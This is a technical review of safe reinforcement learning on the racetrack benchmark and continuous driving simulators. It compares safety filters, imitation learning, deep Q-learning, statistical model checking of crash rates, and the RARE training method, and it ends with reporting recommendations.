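They compared their algorithm with ten others on simulated robots and an F-16 aircraft, using 1,000 test runs, and it came first or second on every task. The theory assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, which is not true on a slippery racetrack. In a separate test, they added random disturbances to the half-cheetah robot. With disturbances up to a moderate level, their algorithm's best success rate at reaching a target and staying safe was 8% to 22% above the nearest competitor's. With the strongest disturbances, all the algorithms did equally badly. These figures use the best of three training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

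### Blocking unsafe moves

A safety filter checks each action and replaces it if it could lead to a crash. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes an early form that kept a robot from hitting walls or a moving opponent on grids of 9 by 9 and 15 by 9 cells. The filters took two seconds or less to build, and the robot tended to learn faster with them. Pathare and colleagues use a filter for their truck's lane changes, and they got fewer collision-free policies when they removed it.

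*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a safety filter need not make the final policy slower than avoiding failure requires. The theorem assumes a *perfect* filter, which blocks an action only if it could lead to a state from which the agent might be unable to avoid failure. An ordinary learning algorithm can then train on the task reward alone, with the filter always on. If it finds the best policy under the filter, that policy is also the best of all policies that never fail.

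On a racetrack without noise, such a filter is easy to compute. Suppose a car at speed 4 has ten free cells before a wall it can't steer around. If it keeps its speed, it covers four cells and has six left, just enough to stop. If it accelerates to 5, it has five cells left but needs ten to stop, so the filter blocks the acceleration.

Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a simulated car with continuous controls. In one task the car had to reach a goal among pillars, and in the other it had to drive fast round a circle inside a wall. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and permitted the action only if the car stopped safely. With this filter, the car had no violations in five training runs on each task, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of an ordinary learner and of a standard method for constrained problems. Another filter, which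 needed less computation and relied on a network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations. The counts don't include any violations during the earlier training of the fallback policy that stops the car.

The theorem is much less useful on a racetrack with noise. Because any number of accelerations can fail in a row, a moving car is completely safe only if coasting would take it over the finish line. On a track with a bend, a perfect filter would therefore keep the car parked on the start line. The theorem would still hold, since staying parked would be the best policy that never crashes, but the car would never finish.

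A filter for a noisy track has to accept some risk, as in Bouton and colleagues' junction experiment. It could block any acceleration that leads to a state with a crash chance above 5%. With noise of 0.1, a car at speed 4 in the earlier dead end would then need 11 free cells, which leaves a 3.9% chance of crashing. But a 5% limit on each state does not keep the risk over a whole run below 5%. A car that took a 3.9% risk at each of five bends would crash in 18% of runs.

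## Training policies and comparing how they drive

A policy can learn the racetrack from rewards or by imitating a planner that computes the fastest route. Gros and colleagues compared the two approaches on Barto-small, and Gros added more tests in his thesis. The policies that imitated the planner chose the fastest move more often than the policy trained on rewards, but crashed far more often on a slippery road.

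### The expert and its pupils

The expert in this comparison is A*, a search algorithm that finds a shortest plan by extending the most promising partial plans first. Given a position and a velocity, it returns the first acceleration of a route that reaches the finish in the fewest moves. *Imitation learning* trains a policy to choose the same acceleration.

In *passive* imitation, the expert's answers form a fixed data set. Gros and colleagues built six such data sets, each with about 100,000 entries. Some contain positions and velocities sampled from the whole track, while others include each step the expert takes to the finish. They trained neural networks and two kinds of linear policy on each set. The linear policies score each acceleration by a weighted sum of the inputs.

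When a policy trains only on a fixed data set, one poor move can take the car somewhere the expert would never have gone, where the policy has had little practice and is more likely to make another mistake. DAGGER (Dataset Aggregation) addresses this by letting the partly trained policy drive. The expert labels every state the policy reaches, and the policy then trains on the enlarged data set. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced the method and tested it on a kart-racing game, where a policy trained only on a human's laps did not improve as the human drove more of them. On the racetrack benchmark, DAGGER started from a network trained on one of the six data sets and added 100,000 labels over 20 rounds.

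Deep Q-learning, which learns without an expert, is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. Here it used the rewards of 100 and −50 and a discount factor of 0.99. The program kept the last 100,000 moves in a *replay buffer* and trained on random samples from it. At first every move was random, and after each run the program multiplied the chance of a random move by 0.999.

All the neural networks were the same size, with 5,769 adjustable weights. Each took 15 numbers as input: the car's position and velocity, its distance to a wall in eight directions, and three measures of its distance to the finish. Each had two hidden layers of 64 units and nine outputs, one for each acceleration.

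The methods use equal networks, but the comparison is unequal in other ways. For each method, Gros and colleagues report the best policy they found, from 120 candidates each for passive networks and DAGGER but only eight for deep Q-learning. This favours imitation, but deep Q-learning could experience many more than 100,000 moves because new moves replace old ones in the buffer.

Four of the eight deep Q-networks were snapshots from the point in training with the best average return over 100 runs. Meerkamp (2020), in *Deep Statistical Model Refinement*, objects that this rule favours lucky networks, for instance when many of the 100 runs start near the finish. Luck also affects crash counts, since a policy that crashes in 2% of runs has a 13% chance of getting through 100 runs without a crash.

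### How often each policy finished

Each policy drove 10,000 runs of at most 1,000 moves from the same starting states. Every method finished all its runs from the start line without noise, but their results differed in the other five settings.

| Share of runs that reached the goal | Deep Q-learning | DAGGER | Passive network | Logistic regression | Linear discriminant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
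| Start line, noise | 99.27% | 64.24% | 47.61% | 51.22% | 40.16% |
| Random position, no noise | 100% | 92.37% | 57.10% | 49.51% | 24.32% |
| Random position, noise | 99.28% | 76.67% | 47.79% | 46.04% | 22.86% |
| Random position and velocity, no noise | 65.05% | 60.04% | 42.95% | 38.02% | 16.02% |
| Random position and velocity, noise | 60.09% | 44.96% | 33.81% | 31.47% | 15.62% |

Almost all the other runs ended when the car hit a wall. With 10,000 runs, chance could shift the results by about one percentage point either way, so it doesn't explain the large gaps between these particular policies.

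Logistic regression, a linear method, did nearly as well as the passive network in most settings and slightly better from the start line with noise, so using a more flexible model for imitation evidently helped little.

The bottom two rows understate the differences because they include starts from which no car could avoid a wall. Deep Q-learning finished 65.05% of these runs without noise, so at most 34.95% were impossible to finish. If that many were impossible, DAGGER finished about 92% of the remaining runs, the same share as when the car started at rest.

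Deep Q-learning also took the most moves to finish on average, even more than the linear policies. The average leaves out crashed runs, which could distort the comparison, but deep Q-learning was still slower when crashes played no part. No policy crashed from the start line without noise, and in the example drives that Gros plots for this setting, the deep Q-network strays furthest from the shortest route.

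### Optimal, secure and fatal moves

To see where the extra moves came from, Gros and colleagues sorted single decisions into three kinds, ignoring noise:

- An *optimal* move begins a shortest crash-free route to the finish.
- A *fatal* move hits a wall or leads to a state from which a crash is unavoidable.
- A *secure* move is neither. The car can still finish, but it will take longer.

Suppose a car at speed 3 has six free cells ahead and must come to rest in the last of them. Holding its speed for one move is optimal, because the car can then brake steadily, covering 3, 2 and 1 cells and stopping on the fourth move. Braking at once is secure but not optimal, because the car then needs at least five moves. Accelerating is fatal, because the car would cover four cells, leaving two, and then have to cover at least three on its next move.

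The table gives the results of 2,000 tests per policy, with random standing starts and no noise. The fifth column is calculated from the measured rate of fatal moves and shows how often a policy would crash in a 15-move run at that rate.

| Policy | Optimal | Secure | Fatal | Implied crash rate | Actual crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | 70.60% | 28.05% | 1.35% | 18% | 0% |
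| DAGGER | 84.90% | 9.25% | 5.85% | 60% | 8% |
| Passive network | 95.65% | 3.70% | 0.65% | 9% | 43% |
| Logistic regression | 89.85% | 5.50% | 4.65% | 51% | 50% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 88.70% | 7.60% | 3.70% | 43% | 76% |

On single moves, the passive network did best of the five, choosing optimal moves most often and fatal moves least often. (Gros writes at one point that it chose fatal moves very often, but his figures show the opposite.) Yet it crashed in 43% of runs. To crash that often in 15 moves, it would have to choose a fatal move about 3.7% of the time, which is more than five times the measured rate. It must therefore have driven into states where it did much worse than in the test.

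The deep Q-network shows the reverse pattern. Without noise, a fatal move always ends in a crash, and this network never crashed in 10,000 runs, so its fatal moves must belong to states that it does not reach when it drives itself. Gros and colleagues similarly think that deep Q-learning and DAGGER both avoid places where they might make a fatal decision, even when the way through is faster.

A high share of optimal moves is weak evidence of safe driving, because the share depends on which states the experimenter tests and gives no extra weight to the few decisions that crash the car.

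### Why the copies crash

Gros and colleagues attribute the crashes to the fastest route, which runs so close to the walls that a small error in copying the expert can make the car hit one. A network that matches the expert on 95% of moves still departs from it about once every 20 moves.

Training on the expert's choices probably makes this worse. Each label identifies the acceleration the expert chose but gives no information about the other eight. In the corridor example, braking too early and accelerating into the wall both count only as failures to match the label. Deep Q-learning instead estimates a value for every acceleration, so its training reflects that braking early lowers the return by about one point, while a crash lowers it by more than 100.

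Two features of the experiment, rather than imitation itself, could also explain the result. One is that the expert, A*, ignores noise and plans as though every acceleration will work. Meerkamp, who compared his own policies with A* routes, notes that he computed those routes without noise and that the best routes become longer on a slippery road because the car must drive more carefully. In the corridor, the expert recommends holding speed 3 for one more move. The car then needs three successful brakes in a row, and with noise of 0.1 it crashes 27% of the time. A car that brakes from the start crashes 3.7% of the time.

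Every policy finished every run from the start line without noise, so noise accounts for the whole gap there. It accounts for much less with random standing starts, where it raised the passive network's crash rate by only nine points from 43%, and DAGGER's by 16 points from 8%.

Some of Gros's later tests help explain deep Q-learning's lead over DAGGER because they include deep Q-networks trained entirely without noise, so that accelerations never failed during training. On the slippery track from the start line, these networks finished about 81% of runs, compared with 99% for a network trained with noise and 64% for the policies copied with DAGGER. Training with noise thus accounts for roughly half of deep Q-learning's 35-point lead. This estimate is rough because it rests on a handful of networks.

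The other possible explanation is that the methods had different objectives. Gros and colleagues say the two objectives serve the same purpose but are not completely equivalent. The difference is large on a slippery road. With a crash penalty of 50 and a discount factor of 0.99, saving one move is worth about 0.7 percentage points of extra crash risk. A* minimizes only the number of moves, so it would choose a path that saves one move however much noise raised the crash risk. The rewards would never justify the extra 23 points of risk in the corridor. Even a perfect copy of the expert would therefore have driven too aggressively for a test that counts crashes.

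Without noise this conflict disappears, because both objectives favour the shortest crash-free route, but deep Q-learning still did better. A deep Q-learning network trained without noise from random positions finished every noise-free run from a random standing start, while DAGGER finished 92% and the passive network 57%. So the expert's failure to account for noise and the difference in objectives explain a good part of the result on the slippery track, but copying the expert is unreliable even when neither applies.

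It is less clear that deep Q-learning drives cautiously because of foresight. With perfect Q-values and no noise, it would also have taken the shortest route. A wasted move lowers the return by less than one point out of 100, and errors in the network's estimates can easily hide a difference that small. A crash lowers the return so much that these errors rarely hide it. Some of the caution may therefore come from imprecise estimates.

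A cleaner test would train policies to copy an expert that plans for noise, which value iteration could compute on a track this small. If those policies drove safely, the earlier policies' crashes would be mainly due to the actions their expert recommended.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) reviews remedies for accumulating errors that researchers use elsewhere, such as adding noise while collecting demonstrations. On the racetrack, this would show the policy how to recover after a failed acceleration, though A* would still choose the recovery with the smallest margin. The paper also questions the usual explanation that methods like DAGGER help by controlling errors over long runs. Their benefits may come partly from other factors, such as what the policy can represent.

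### Where training runs begin

A particular difficulty for deep Q-learning is reaching the finish at all by random driving. Gros trained six networks on Barto-small from the start line without noise, changing only the random seed. The networks first reached the finish between run 825 and run 3,282, and their average returns first rose above zero between run 2,824 and run 7,577.

In the 20,000 runs on Barto-big that never reached the goal, the car explored the area near the start line thoroughly but saw less and less of the track towards the finish. Longer training would probably have helped little. If the chance of a random move is multiplied by 0.999 after each run, it falls below 1% after about 4,600 runs. The random driving then adds up to only about 1,000 runs' worth, however long training lasts.

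Gros's solution was to start each training run from rest at a random position on the track. Some of these positions are so close to the finish that even random driving reaches it. The network learns that states near the finish are valuable, and can then steer cars that start farther back toward those states. With this change, training on Barto-big needed half as many runs to succeed. When Gros put the car back on the start line, it finished every noise-free run without crashing.

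The method depends on the network's ability to generalise. On Barto-small, one network trained only from the start line had visited a cell in the lower right corner just four times, and never at rest. When started there from a standstill, it still reached the finish. A table of Q-values would have had no information about that state.

Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, saw the same contrast on the ring. When runs began at the start line, the car first reached the goal after about 17,000 runs, while with random starting positions it got there shortly after training began. The ring has two routes, and the network trained from the start line happened to find the lower one first, kept using it and never learned the top part of the track.

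The two kinds of training need a common test because their training curves are not comparable. Random starts are often close to the goal, so those runs are shorter and discounting reduces the reward less. A higher curve may therefore only reflect easier starts.

### Training in one setting and driving in another

Gros compared four networks on Barto-small, one for each combination of starting position and noise in training, and tested each in all four settings. The table shows their crash rates.

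| Trained from | Tested from start line, no noise | Start line, noise | Random position, no noise | Random position, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start line, no noise | 0% | 19.1% | 6.3% | 13.1% |
| Start line, noise | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Random position, no noise | 0% | 18.3% | 0% | 11.3% |
| Random position, noise | 0% | 10.8% | 0% | 2.2% |

A noise-free test from the start line would have shown no difference in safety between these networks. On the slippery track, both networks trained without noise crashed in 11% to 19% of runs. Training from random starts barely reduced these crashes, although it eliminated those on unfamiliar parts of the dry track.

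The network trained with noise and random starting positions crashed five times as often from the start line as from random positions, probably because runs from the line are longer and give the car more room to build up speed. Only a small share of its training runs had started at the line.

Gros considers this network the best overall. It had the highest average return in its own setting and the second highest in the other three. He describes it as more stable than the others and suggests that it learned to handle almost any situation because it explored more widely.

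The network trained from the start line with noise had the lowest crash rates, crashing in no more than 0.4% of runs in any setting. However, when started from random positions, it timed out in 3.4% of runs without noise and 3.9% with noise, while the other three networks never timed out. Without noise, a fixed policy that returns to an earlier state will repeat the same loop until time runs out. This network still finished 97.9% of runs on average across the four tests, compared with 96.8% for the network Gros chose.

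The two rankings differ because average return also rewards speed, and because a timeout gives no reward while a crash subtracts 50. Each kind of training produced only one network, so a different random seed could reverse a gap of one percentage point in finishing rate. Seed variation is less likely to explain the gap between crash rates of 0.4% and 10.8% on the original task, where the car begins at the start line on a slippery track.

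## Measuring crash probability and retraining where it is high

Average return is a weak test of safety because it also rewards speed. In *DSMC Evaluation Stages with Restart*, Müller (2022) compares two drives on Barto-big with a goal reward of 100 and a discount factor of 0.99. One car drives fast, passes close to the walls and finishes in 29 moves, for a return of 75.5. The other keeps to the middle of the track and finishes in 37 moves, for a return of 69.6. With Müller's crash penalty of 20, a policy that drove like the first car could crash at the end of 6.4% of its runs and still match the average return of a policy that always finished in 37 moves.

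An average over starting positions can also hide a high crash rate in one part of the track. Suppose a policy crashes in 60% of runs from a dead end that contains 5% of the cells, and in 0.5% of runs from everywhere else. Averaged over all cells, its crash rate is only 3.5%.

If the reward is 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, without discounting, the average return equals the probability of finishing. But random driving may never reach the goal on a large map, so researchers usually train on a reward that is easier to learn from and measure the crash rate separately.

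### How many runs a crash rate needs

On a track without noise, a fixed policy always drives the same way from the same state, so one run from each start state shows whether it crashes. On a slippery track, runs from the same state can end differently, so the measured crash rate is an estimate and needs an error bound.

Suppose a policy never crashes in 10,000 runs. If its true crash rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the crash rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

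p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

The true rate could therefore be as high as 0.03%, or one crash in about 3,300 runs. After *n* runs without a crash, the upper limit on the crash rate is about 3/*n*, so 100 such runs only show that the rate is probably below 3%.

To decide on the number of runs in advance, a researcher can use Hoeffding's inequality. It limits the chance that an estimate from *n* independent runs misses the true probability by more than ε:

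P(error > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

If κ is the largest acceptable chance of such a miss, then

n = ln(2/κ) / (2ε²)

runs are enough. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, this gives ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400 runs.

| Largest error | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,060 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 2,649,159 |

Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true probability is, so it requires more runs than necessary when crashes are rare. After 10,000 runs, it guarantees an error of at most 1.4 percentage points. If 40 of those runs ended in a crash, an exact binomial calculation would put the crash rate between 0.29% and 0.54%. Even an error of one percentage point is too large for safe policies, because crash rates of 0.1% and 0.9% would be indistinguishable.

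These bounds account only for random variation in the test runs. They apply to one trained network on one simulated track, and a network trained from another random seed may crash far more often.

### Mapping the risk

*Deep statistical model checking* uses this kind of sampling to measure how a neural network drives from each part of a track. It works as follows:

1. The researcher supplies a formal model of the track, which gives the possible next states and their probabilities for every state and acceleration.
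2. The trained network, which no longer changes, picks the acceleration in each state. Only the noise remains to chance.
3. From a chosen start state, the program simulates a run to its end and records whether the car finished, crashed or timed out.
4. The program repeats the third step until the estimate meets the error bound.
5. It then moves on to the next start state, usually the car at rest on another open cell.

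The result is a map of the track, with each cell coloured by the chance of finishing or crashing from there. Müller mapped a policy on Barto-big this way and found that the policy was weakest at the top and on the left. The method treats the network as a black box, so it works for any policy that can pick an action.

The Maze map in the Saarland work has 606 open cells. Measuring the crash probability from each to within 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 16 million runs in total by Hoeffding's inequality. The confidence level applies to each cell separately, so at 95%, as many as 30 of the 606 estimates could be expected to miss by more than the stated error. A researcher who wants 95% confidence that all of them hold at once can divide κ, the allowed probability of a miss, by 606. At an error of 0.01, this raises the requirement from about 18,400 runs per cell to about 50,500.

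The Maze map is small enough that crash probabilities could also be computed exactly, without sampling. It has at most 155,136 states, so a program could run the network on each one to get its action and then solve equations for the probabilities. Sampling is more useful when there are too many states to list.

### Sending training to the weak places

*Evaluation stages* use these measurements during training. After a warm-up period, the program pauses training at regular intervals and divides the start states into regions. It then tests the current policy from one state in each region and gives the region a score *E* between 0 and 1. The score can be the chance of reaching the goal or a rescaled average return.

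The program can respond to the scores in two ways. One is to start more training runs in weak regions. It chooses region *J* with a probability proportional to

β(J) × (1 − E(J) + m)

where β(J) is the region's original share of starts, and the minimum *m* keeps good regions from dropping out. Suppose three regions originally have equal shares and the policy finishes from them with probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.25. If *m* is 0, their new shares are 5%, 20% and 75%. If *m* is 0.2, they are 16%, 25% and 59%.

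The other response keeps the same starting positions but changes which stored moves the network trains on. A move gets a higher priority in the replay buffer if its run began in a weak region, regardless of where the move itself took place. For example, a move next to the finish line gets a high priority if the car started from a dead end.

Researchers at Saarland University first tested both versions in 2021. They used Barto-big and two maps of their own, Maze and River, which contain dead ends. The car started at rest on a random open cell. Noise was 50% on Barto-big and River and 10% on Maze. They kept Gros's rewards of 100 and −50 and added a penalty of 5 for a move that left the state unchanged. The comparison also included ordinary deep Q-learning and *prioritized replay*, a variant that trains more often on moves whose outcomes the network predicted badly.

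On Maze and River, evaluation stages cut the variance in return between starting cells by up to about half and raised the average return somewhat. When the score was the chance of finishing, that chance rose on both maps, most in the dead ends, where the car must drive away from the goal before approaching it. The chance of finishing did not improve on Barto-big, which the researchers attributed to the map's simpler layout.

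In one of Müller's two examples from Maze, starting more runs in weak regions raised the average chance of finishing from 62% with ordinary deep Q-learning to 72%. In the other, changing the replay priorities raised the average return from 0 with prioritized replay to 47. These are illustrations, so they do not show how much the gains vary between random seeds.

All the methods in the 2021 comparison had the same number of training runs, but the evaluation runs were additional. By Hoeffding's inequality, scoring 606 cells to within 0.05 takes about 447,000 runs, more than four times the 100,000 that Müller later used to train each deep Q-network. Evaluation runs do not update the network, so the baselines did not get less training data. But a researcher with a fixed number of simulation runs could have trained the baselines for much longer.

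### When every run starts on the line

Evaluation stages can focus training only on places where a run may begin. When Müller allowed starts only on the starting line of the River-deadend map, a policy trained this way reached the goal in just 80% of runs and drove well only on the far left of the map.

Müller's solution was to save states the car visited during training and use them as extra starting points. The program chose these states in one of four ways: at random, by going back five moves from a crash, by finding where the network's estimated value dropped sharply, or by picking states unfamiliar to the network. In early experiments, a car that started too often from saved states lost the ability to drive from the real start. The program therefore gave saved states more weight only as the policy got better at finishing from the starting line, and kept that weight between 0.2 and 0.8.

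Müller trained 510 networks, including baselines, from the starting lines of three maps. Noise was 50% on River-deadend and 25% on Maze and Hansen-bigger. Neither baseline learned to finish Hansen-bigger, which has the longest route, but both new methods did, whichever way the program chose the saved states. On Maze, the replay method improved the chance of finishing by up to 15%, while the method that changes the starting positions gained only 3%. The gains on River-deadend were small because a goal line lies straight ahead of the start and the baselines already did well.

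Across the three maps and four ways of choosing states, the starting-position method beat its baseline in 9 of 12 comparisons and the replay method in 10. These counts somewhat overstate the advantage, because Müller picked the best of four settings for how far apart the saved states had to be for each of the new methods' results, and the baselines had no such setting to tune.

When the score was average return, the replay method did no better than its baseline on River-deadend, in either return or variance. Müller also tried *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), an algorithm that adjusts the probability of each action directly instead of choosing actions by their Q-values. Even after 400,000 runs, none of the best PPO networks could finish Maze or Hansen-bigger from the starting line, with or without saved states. On River-deadend, most of them learned only to drive in a straight line. Müller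 suggests that they didn't get past this because learning to turn would have caused more crashes at first.

### Telling dangerous places from badly driven ones

A policy may score low in a state because it drives badly or because the state is dangerous for any policy, and extra training helps only with bad driving. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (2025), Gros, Müller and colleagues address this with RARE, a method they first presented in 2024. RARE ranks states by *regret*, the gap between the best possible score and the current one. Since the best possible score is unknown, RARE uses the best score it has recorded for nearby states, or 1 if it has recorded none.

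Suppose the best policy finishes 40% of runs from a narrow alley and the current policy finishes 38%. From a wide bend, the best policy finishes 95% and the current one 75%. Evaluation stages without regret would give the alley a weight of 0.62 and the bend 0.25, so most of the extra training would go to the alley, where the policy can barely improve. With regret, the weights would be 0.02 for the alley and 0.20 for the bend.

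Like Müller's method, RARE restarts training runs from saved states. It saves a state if the network's value estimate changes abruptly on the next move or if the state is unfamiliar. Every 10,000 runs, it cuts the saved states to about one for every four open cells and tests the policy from each remaining state. It then either starts more runs from the states where regret is high or replays more moves from runs that began in those states. The printed formula for the first option gives probabilities that do not add up to 1, so the program has to rescale them.

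Gros and colleagues tested RARE on the same three maps as Müller, with the same noise. They added a third baseline, Go-Explore, which restarts from the states it has visited least often. In one example, where the car starts in the lower right corner of a map, the probability of reaching the goal was 0.50 with deep Q-learning, 0.65 with Go-Explore and 0.74 with RARE. Both versions of RARE beat all the baselines on Maze and Hansen-bigger, but RARE brought no clear gain on River-deadend. On a separate grid with a door and moving obstacles, RARE learned to reach the goal, but neither version of deep Q-learning ever found it.

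Even in the example with the largest reported numbers, RARE's policy failed to finish 26% of runs. The averages also leave out any training attempt that never reached the goal, so a method that often fails to learn can look as good as a reliable one. For example, if three networks finish 70% of runs and two never finish, the reported average is 70%, although the average over all five is 42%.

Gros and colleagues tested the effect of regret on its own by adding a narrow alley to Maze. No policy could finish reliably from the alley. Go-Explore never learned to drive out of it. RARE without regret did, but spent too much of its training there. Adding regret moved some of that training elsewhere and raised both the average return and the chance of finishing. Gros and colleagues designed the map to show this effect, so the result is weak evidence of how often regret matters on ordinary tracks.

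### Continuous controls

*Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Scherer, 2025) combined RARE with PPO and with *soft actor-critic* (SAC), another algorithm that can handle continuous controls. Scherer tested these combinations on a simple point-shaped robot and a harder-to-steer car in a simulator called Safety Gymnasium. One task was to drive in a circle between walls, and another was to reach a series of targets among obstacles. Scherer ended a run whenever the robot violated a safety rule, for example by touching a hazard.

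For the circle task, Scherer trained five networks per setting. RARE with SAC raised the car's average survival rate at both difficulty levels that had walls. With PPO, the results for the car were mixed. At the middle level, PPO without RARE had slightly better averages, but RARE cut the standard deviation of the survival rate between networks from 0.22 to 0.06. With the point robot at the hardest level, SAC without RARE survived almost every run, and both RARE versions did considerably worse. Scherer suspects that one bad network pulled the average down, but only a larger experiment could confirm this.

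The target task had only one network per setting, so chance could explain many of the differences. Still, one result shows that survival rates can mislead. When the car received rewards only for reaching targets, PPO alone survived 85% of runs at the hardest level, and RARE with PPO survived 36%. But each target was worth 5, and PPO's average return was 1.30, compared with 5.58 for RARE with PPO. The PPO car probably survived by doing very little, just as a racetrack car can avoid crashes by timing out.

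Scherer's experiments also only partly tested RARE as a safety method. During training, the program searched for states where the return could improve and did not measure survival. The final tests estimated the probability of survival only to within 0.1, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

### What these methods require

Deep statistical model checking needs a model that a computer can run thousands of times from a chosen state. Evaluation stages need many of these runs during training, and some of them end in crashes. This is practical in a grid simulation but not with a real car. The results also depend on how accurate the model is. If the real road is more slippery than the simulated one, the error bound does not cover the difference.

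RARE also has to restore saved states. On the racetrack, this means setting two numbers for the position and two for the velocity. Safety Gymnasium had no function for restoring states, so Scherer changed its code to restore the robot's joints, motor commands and surroundings. If a simulator cannot restore states, Gros and colleagues suggest using another policy to drive the car back to the saved state. That policy would need training too, and it might crash on the way if the track is slippery.

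The tested states also have to represent the situations the car meets at each place on the track. A map made from standing starts can miss the most dangerous situations, in which the car arrives at high speed. Scherer's version of RARE had a similar problem because it grouped saved states by position, although the obstacles moved between runs and the same position could be safe in one run and dangerous in the next.

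### What to report

A fair report of a racetrack result should contain:

- The map, the noise, the starting states, the rule for detecting collisions, what happens after a crash and the maximum number of moves.
- All the rewards and the discount factor, because together they determine how much risk is worth taking.
- The shares of runs that finish, crash and time out, with the number of test runs and an error bound. "No crashes" should read "no crashes in 10,000 runs, so the crash rate is probably below 0.03%".
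- The average number of moves, with a note on whether it includes runs that crashed or timed out.
- The crash rate from the worst starting states as well as the average. If the grid is small enough, the report should also give the lowest crash rate that any policy could achieve from those states while still trying to finish, so that readers can tell bad driving from a dangerous place.
- The number of networks trained from different random seeds and the result for each, including those that never learned to finish.
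- The number of policies and settings tried for each method, and how the researcher picked the one in the results. The final test should use new runs. If 20 policies each crash in 2% of runs, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them gets through 100 runs without a crash.
- The total number of simulated runs for each method, including those used to evaluate policies during training.

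## Checking whether a result carries over to realistic racing

A racetrack finding carries over to realistic racing only if it does not depend on anything the grid simplifies. The grid keeps one important piece of physics, that stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed, but it leaves out continuous control, tyre grip limits, other cars and imperfect sensing.

### What the grid leaves out

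A real driver can turn the wheel or press the pedals by any amount, many times a second. A program cannot compare Q-values for every possible action, as it can for the benchmark's nine accelerations, so researchers use algorithms such as PPO and SAC.

The benchmark does not model tyre grip. The car's horizontal and vertical accelerations are independent, so it can brake and turn at full strength in the same move. Real tyres have a limited amount of grip for both, so hard braking leaves less for steering. The chance that an acceleration fails on the grid is also the same at every speed, while a real car is more likely to slide when it corners near the limit of its grip. Slowing down on the grid only leaves more room to recover from a failed acceleration, but on a real track it also makes a slide less likely, so caution should help more there.

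Walls don't move, but an opponent can block a line that was clear one lap earlier. The grid policy also receives its exact position and velocity, and with training it can learn where every wall is. If the car could instead detect walls no more than six cells ahead, any speed above 4 would be unsafe on an unfamiliar track, however strongly the rewards favoured speed, because the car needs all six cells to stop from speed 4.

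Findings that follow from the arithmetic of rewards are the most likely to carry over despite these changes. With or without a grid, a lower discount factor makes more risk worth taking, and a parked car never hits a wall. The direction of effects seen in training, such as severe penalties stopping a network from learning, might also carry over. Exact settings probably won't, since Gros's best crash penalty did not transfer even from one grid map to another.

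### Two continuous racetracks

Farama Foundation's *Racetrack*, a continuous task that shares the benchmark's name, is part of a collection of driving tasks called highway-env. The car must follow a track and avoid other vehicles. It senses its surroundings as a 12 by 12 grid of three-metre cells, which shows where the road and the vehicles are but not how fast the vehicles are moving.

The reward appears in Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.racetrack_env*. If *d* is the car's distance from the centre of its lane, *a* is the steering action, and *crash* is 1 after a collision and 0 otherwise, the default reward for each step on the road is

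[1 + 1/(1 + 4d²) − 0.3|a| − crash] / 2

A car that is off the road earns 0 per step, and a centred car with straight wheels earns 1. A car one metre off centre earns 0.6. If a centred car crashes, it earns 0.5 on that step and the run ends.

The explicit crash penalty is therefore tiny compared with the future reward lost in a crash. With a discount factor of 0.99, perfect driving over a long run is worth about 100, and a crash at the start loses nearly all of it. Raising the penalty barely changes this, because the program rescales the total so that the best reward stays at 1. With a penalty of 9 instead of 1, a centred crash earns 0.1 instead of 0.5, but a car one metre off centre now earns 0.92. The change mainly makes lane position matter less, so varying the penalty here would test something different from Gros's experiment.

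By default, the car can only steer, and the reward has no term for speed or distance traveled. If a user enabled the throttle without changing the reward, parking would be optimal, because a car stopped in the middle of its lane gets the maximum reward at every step. To study the tradeoff between progress and crashes, the user would have to add both speed control and a reward for progress.

The second task, FormulaOne, comes from *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a collection built for research on safe learning. It tracks reward and collision cost separately, with a limit on the cost. The agent controls the speed of the car's rear wheels and the angle of its front wheels. The reward rises as the car approaches the next of seven goals, and reaching a goal adds 10. On the two harder levels, which have 200 barriers, each step in contact with a barrier or wall adds 1 to the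 cost. A collision does not end the run, so at 25 steps per second, about one second of contact uses up the usual limit of 25.

Limited sensing is a serious problem in Safety-Gymnasium's *Formula One* task because the car starts every run unable to detect its goal. The car starts at one of seven checkpoints with its goal at the next. It detects goals and barriers only within a distance of 3, but the listed checkpoints are all more than 9 apart.

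On simpler tasks with the same car, a cost limit can have very different effects. Ji and colleagues report that on a task with a series of goals among hazards, ordinary PPO earned a reward of 11.3 at a cost of 106. TRPO-Lagrangian, a different algorithm with an adjusted penalty, earned 13.4 at a cost of 19. But PPO with an adjusted penalty earned only 2.9, so the higher reward may come more from the choice of algorithm than from the penalty. On a harder version of the task, PPO earned 9.6 at a cost of 158, and none of the eight constrained methods earned more than 1.2.

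### Fewer collisions without a warning

A simulator usually records a collision only when it happens, so the learner receives no direct warning. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested whether CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a description, could supply one. They used it to compare frames from a driving simulator with descriptions of safe driving and of danger, such as a car about to hit a barrier.

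A higher safe-driving score added a small bonus to the policy's reward, and the average danger score helped determine how the collision penalty was adjusted. The policy did not receive the pictures as input. The comparison method, PPO-Lagrangian, adjusts the penalty using collision costs alone.

They first tested the method in MetaDrive, a traffic simulator, and counted runs as catastrophic if their cost exceeded 100.

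| MetaDrive setting | Networks per method | Catastrophic runs, PPO-Lagrangian | With image scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% |

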